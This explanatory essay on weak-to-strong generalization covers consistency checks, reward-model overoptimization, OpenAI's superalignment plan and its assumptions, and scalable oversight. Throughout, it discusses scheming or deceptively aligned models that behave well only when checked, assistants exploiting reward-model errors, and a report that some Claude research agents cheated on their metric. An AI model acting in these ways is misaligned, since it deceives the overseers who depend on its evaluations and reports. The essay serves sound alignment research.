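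This requires the model to generalize from one field to another instead of from easy problems to hard ones. Ansh expects that gap to be smaller, at least for work that resembles computer science, but admits that this is far from guaranteed. A scheming model could probably also tell the two fields apart, behave well where people can check, and cause problems elsewhere.

#### Consistency as a substitute for correct labels

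Burns and colleagues suggest properties that the right generalization should have and that researchers might measure without ground truth. The student should be able to disagree with wrong labels. It should need little change during fine-tuning, because the intended concept should already be natural to it. Its answers should also be consistent with one another.

Leike develops the last idea into a long list of checks. A model's answer to a whole task should match its answers to the parts. Copies of the model that cannot communicate should answer the same question the same way, and their claims should agree with those of copies trained on human labels by weak-to-strong methods. Each check makes lying harder, so a model that passed them all would be either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar".

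In an invented example, ten independent checks each catch a particular lie 20% of the time, so the lie passes all ten only about 11% of the time. If every check depends on the same mistaken human belief, ten may be no better than one. ICM's poem experiment shows that consistent labels can also describe the wrong task. Passing the checks is evidence against some kinds of failure, but it can't replace testing against correct answers.

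In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen evaluate and train language models with peer prediction, a method from the study of incentives. They use it because models have learned to exploit evaluations built on imperfect supervision. Peer prediction usually rewards each participant for how well its answer helps predict the others' answers, which favors honest and informative answers even when nobody knows the truth. Such schemes generally have difficulty when participants share an error or coordinate their answers, and models trained on similar data may share errors even without coordinating.

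Burns and colleagues leave open whether researchers can estimate a student's error without labels, or predict it for much larger models from a trend across smaller ones. They say researchers need to understand when and why their methods work, because strong benchmark scores alone would not justify trusting the methods in high-stakes use.

### Optimizing against a reward model

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary responses and still be unsafe to train an assistant with. Training favors whichever responses score highest, including those that the reward model badly overrates. Suppose one response in a thousand has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above all responses without the flaw. This would barely lower the reward model's accuracy on a test of random responses. But if an assistant writes ten responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, it will choose a flawed response about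 1% of the time, and if it writes a thousand, it will do so about 63% of the time.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore doesn't answer the question. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, trains reward models on comparisons of harmlessness and reports how often they choose the preferred response in about 4,000 test pairs. High accuracy would be encouraging, but it would be little evidence of how well the reward models judge responses that an assistant had learned to produce to get high rewards from them.

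Weak supervision may make the danger worse. If the student has copied a consistent human mistake, an assistant trained with it can learn to exploit that mistake, and the same people are unlikely to notice the result. Burns and colleagues listed robustness to optimization as an open problem, and Leike wrote that December that OpenAI had not yet studied it. The Claude reward model trained with ICM did hold up when used to train an assistant, at least as judged by another reward model. But its labels came from the model itself, so it is only indirect evidence about weak labels.

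A suitable experiment would train three assistants, each with a different reward model: the supervisor, the student or the ceiling model. Researchers would gradually increase optimization and measure the true quality of the responses at each step. If quality began to fall much earlier with the student's rewards than with the ceiling model's, the original PGR would have overstated what weak supervision had achieved.

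A less demanding use would avoid most of the optimization. Burns and colleagues suggest that people could query the student by hand, as an "oracle", for instance by asking whether some code contains a backdoor. Although its answers would not have to withstand an assistant searching for its mistakes, they would still have to be right about code that the questioner cannot assess.

### The plan that the method was meant to serve

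OpenAI did not intend to supervise a vastly superhuman system directly with human labels. Burns and colleagues adopt a plan that Leike and Ilya Sutskever had proposed earlier in 2023:

1. Build a model capable of automating machine learning research, including research on alignment.
2. Align it well enough to do that research safely, using weak-to-strong training along with other methods.
3. Check the result with adversarial testing and by examining the model's internals.
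4. Use a large amount of computing power to have the model work out how to align more capable systems, then repeat the process with those.

Weak-to-strong generalization belongs to the second step. Burns and colleagues expect the first automated researcher to be superhuman in some important ways, so they doubt that RLHF alone would align it. They hope to elicit judgements of safety, honesty, instruction following and code security.

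In the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike divided the researcher's work into two kinds. One is ordinary machine learning engineering, such as running experiments and reading the results. The other is deciding what to investigate, such as which experiments would improve scalable oversight. The Claude agents that searched for weak-to-strong methods mostly did the first kind, optimizing a measure that people had chosen, and some of them cheated. Their work is evidence that part of the plan has become practical, but also that the third step is necessary.

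#### What the plan assumes

Burns and colleagues list six assumptions besides imitation saliency and pretraining leakage. They do not claim that all of them are true, and they call for work to test them or limit the damage if they fail.

| Assumption | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Base models are not deceptively aligned | A model hides its ability or intentions while people train it |
| Elicited concepts withstand optimization, or only need to withstand a little | An assistant learns to exploit errors in the reward model |
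| Future models have a natural concept, such as honesty, that extends to hard cases as people would endorse | Training elicits a concept that matches only in familiar cases |
| Progress is gradual enough | Vastly superhuman systems arrive before moderately superhuman ones have done the research |
| Moderately superhuman models can solve alignment | The problem requires a model too capable for the method to align |
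| Nobody has to settle deep questions about human values first | The researcher model needs answers to them to avoid catastrophe |

The first three concern the training method, and experiments can test them at least in part. The fourth depends largely on how fast developers move and what their models turn out to be capable of. The last two would remain uncertain even if every weak-to-strong experiment recovered the whole performance gap.

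Leike gives rough estimates for the fifth. The target is a model at most about four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) beyond human level in effective pretraining compute. Superintelligence might be more than ten orders of magnitude (ten billion times) beyond it. He thinks plain weak-to-strong training might cover one of the four orders. Because evaluating work is easier than producing it, one or two more might be covered, which would leave one or two for scalable oversight or other methods.

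Leike bases the second figure on earlier work with OpenAI's human labellers, whose ability to judge responses corresponded to about two or three orders of magnitude more compute than their ability to write them. That work used everyday requests to a language model, and there is no guarantee of a similar advantage in alignment research. He calls the target of four a rough educated guess.

Models also develop unevenly. A model that beats human researchers at every relevant task, even the one it is worst at, would probably be far ahead of them at many others. It might therefore be more than four orders of magnitude beyond human level. OpenAI's language experiments spanned about seven orders of magnitude, so they cover gaps of this size, but both models in each pair were weaker than the systems in the plan.

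### Combining the method with scalable oversight

Scalable oversight could reduce how much the student has to correct by itself. Leike gives several ways to combine it with weak-to-strong training. In one, people judge debates between models, and a strong model learns from those judgements to judge new debates. In another, developers break a task into small parts and use weak-to-strong training only for the parts they cannot divide further. They might also train an assistant by scalable oversight alone and use a weak-to-strong reward model as an independent check.

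The last option appeals to Leike because it does not depend on the leap of faith. If the two methods disagree about a response, people know to check it more closely. Agreement is informative only to the extent that the methods' errors differ, and both methods may have started from judgements by the same people.

Ansh goes further, arguing that researchers should treat the two approaches as one line of research and compare each new method against baselines from both. In one proposed combination, a model criticizes two responses, and a human rater then chooses between them and says how confident they are. The reward model trains either on only the confident choices or on all the choices with a confidence loss. In another combination, a person and a weak model solve a task together, and a stronger model trains on their answers, with noise added to discourage it from simply imitating them.

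Practical reasons had kept researchers from combining scalable oversight with weak-to-strong generalization. Scalable oversight needs a weak model that can follow instructions and produce useful criticism, while weak-to-strong experiments are most interesting when the gap between the two models is very large. Ansh observed that a GPT-2-level supervisor made the gap large enough but was far too weak for scalable oversight. The SciQ debate experiment described earlier used larger models to help a weak supervisor, so the two approaches can already be combined when the gap is modest.

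A 2025 forum post, *is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique*, disputes that weak-to-strong generalization is a method that can be combined with others. The post argues that Burns and colleagues introduced it as a model of the problem of supervising superhuman systems. It objects that in some proposed combinations, the term refers only to the hope that a powerful model will generalize well from imperfect labels. One reply describes weak-to-strong generalization as a phenomenon and a research area that particular techniques can use. It also says that people should eventually be the weak supervisors, even if a trusted weaker model supplies some of the data.

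A proposal that adds "weak-to-strong generalization" to debate should specify which loss, filter or other change it means, and also report results without that change. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the change helped or whether better human judgements account for the whole improvement.

A commenter on Ansh's post expects that weak-to-strong methods cannot do well when a model deliberately subverts them, but thinks some forms of scalable oversight could. This is plausible because a student trained on fixed labels can behave differently when it expects not to be checked, and better oversight leaves fewer such situations. The claim is still a prediction, however, and scalable oversight still needs a human judge whom the model cannot easily mislead.

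### How much a successful experiment would show

The PGRs in the published experiments may be accurate and still not apply to superhuman systems. Each experiment used a task whose answers researchers could obtain, and most students had learned from people who already knew how to do it. The students also had no motive to deceive anyone. The results might therefore show only that a cooperative model can recover familiar knowledge from a poor description of the task. People supervising a superhuman model would face questions whose answers no person knows, and the model might try to hide those answers from them.

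Failures in these experiments carry a different weight from successes. If a method cannot elicit knowledge from a cooperative model on a task that people understand, there is little reason to expect it to work on a deceptive model and a task they don't understand. The low PGR on ChatGPT preferences is therefore informative. But the experiments are also harder than the real problem in some ways. GPT-2-level supervisors know far less than people do, and OpenAI's widest gaps between supervisor and student exceed the one that Leike wants to bridge. A method that fails only at those extremes might still be useful to human supervisors.

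Burns and colleagues also judge the research by whether it helps with current models. If people could align GPT-4 to follow instructions with only GPT-3-level supervision, alignment would already become simpler and cheaper. They think findings that never help with current models would suggest that the research is on the wrong track. There is little evidence of such help so far, and the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 found no gain beyond the noise. Even a method that helps now could fail later, since it can depend on human-like knowledge in the pretraining data and stop working when that knowledge is no longer available.

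Experiments could address some of the disagreement. Researchers can make the supervisor easier to imitate, remove a subject from the pretraining data, use human labels, or optimize harder against the reward model, and check whether the gain persists after each change. If it persisted with all of these changes combined, the sceptic's case would be much weaker for models that are not trying to deceive. More successes would add little evidence about a model that recognizes experiments and behaves well in them, because such a model would produce the same results.
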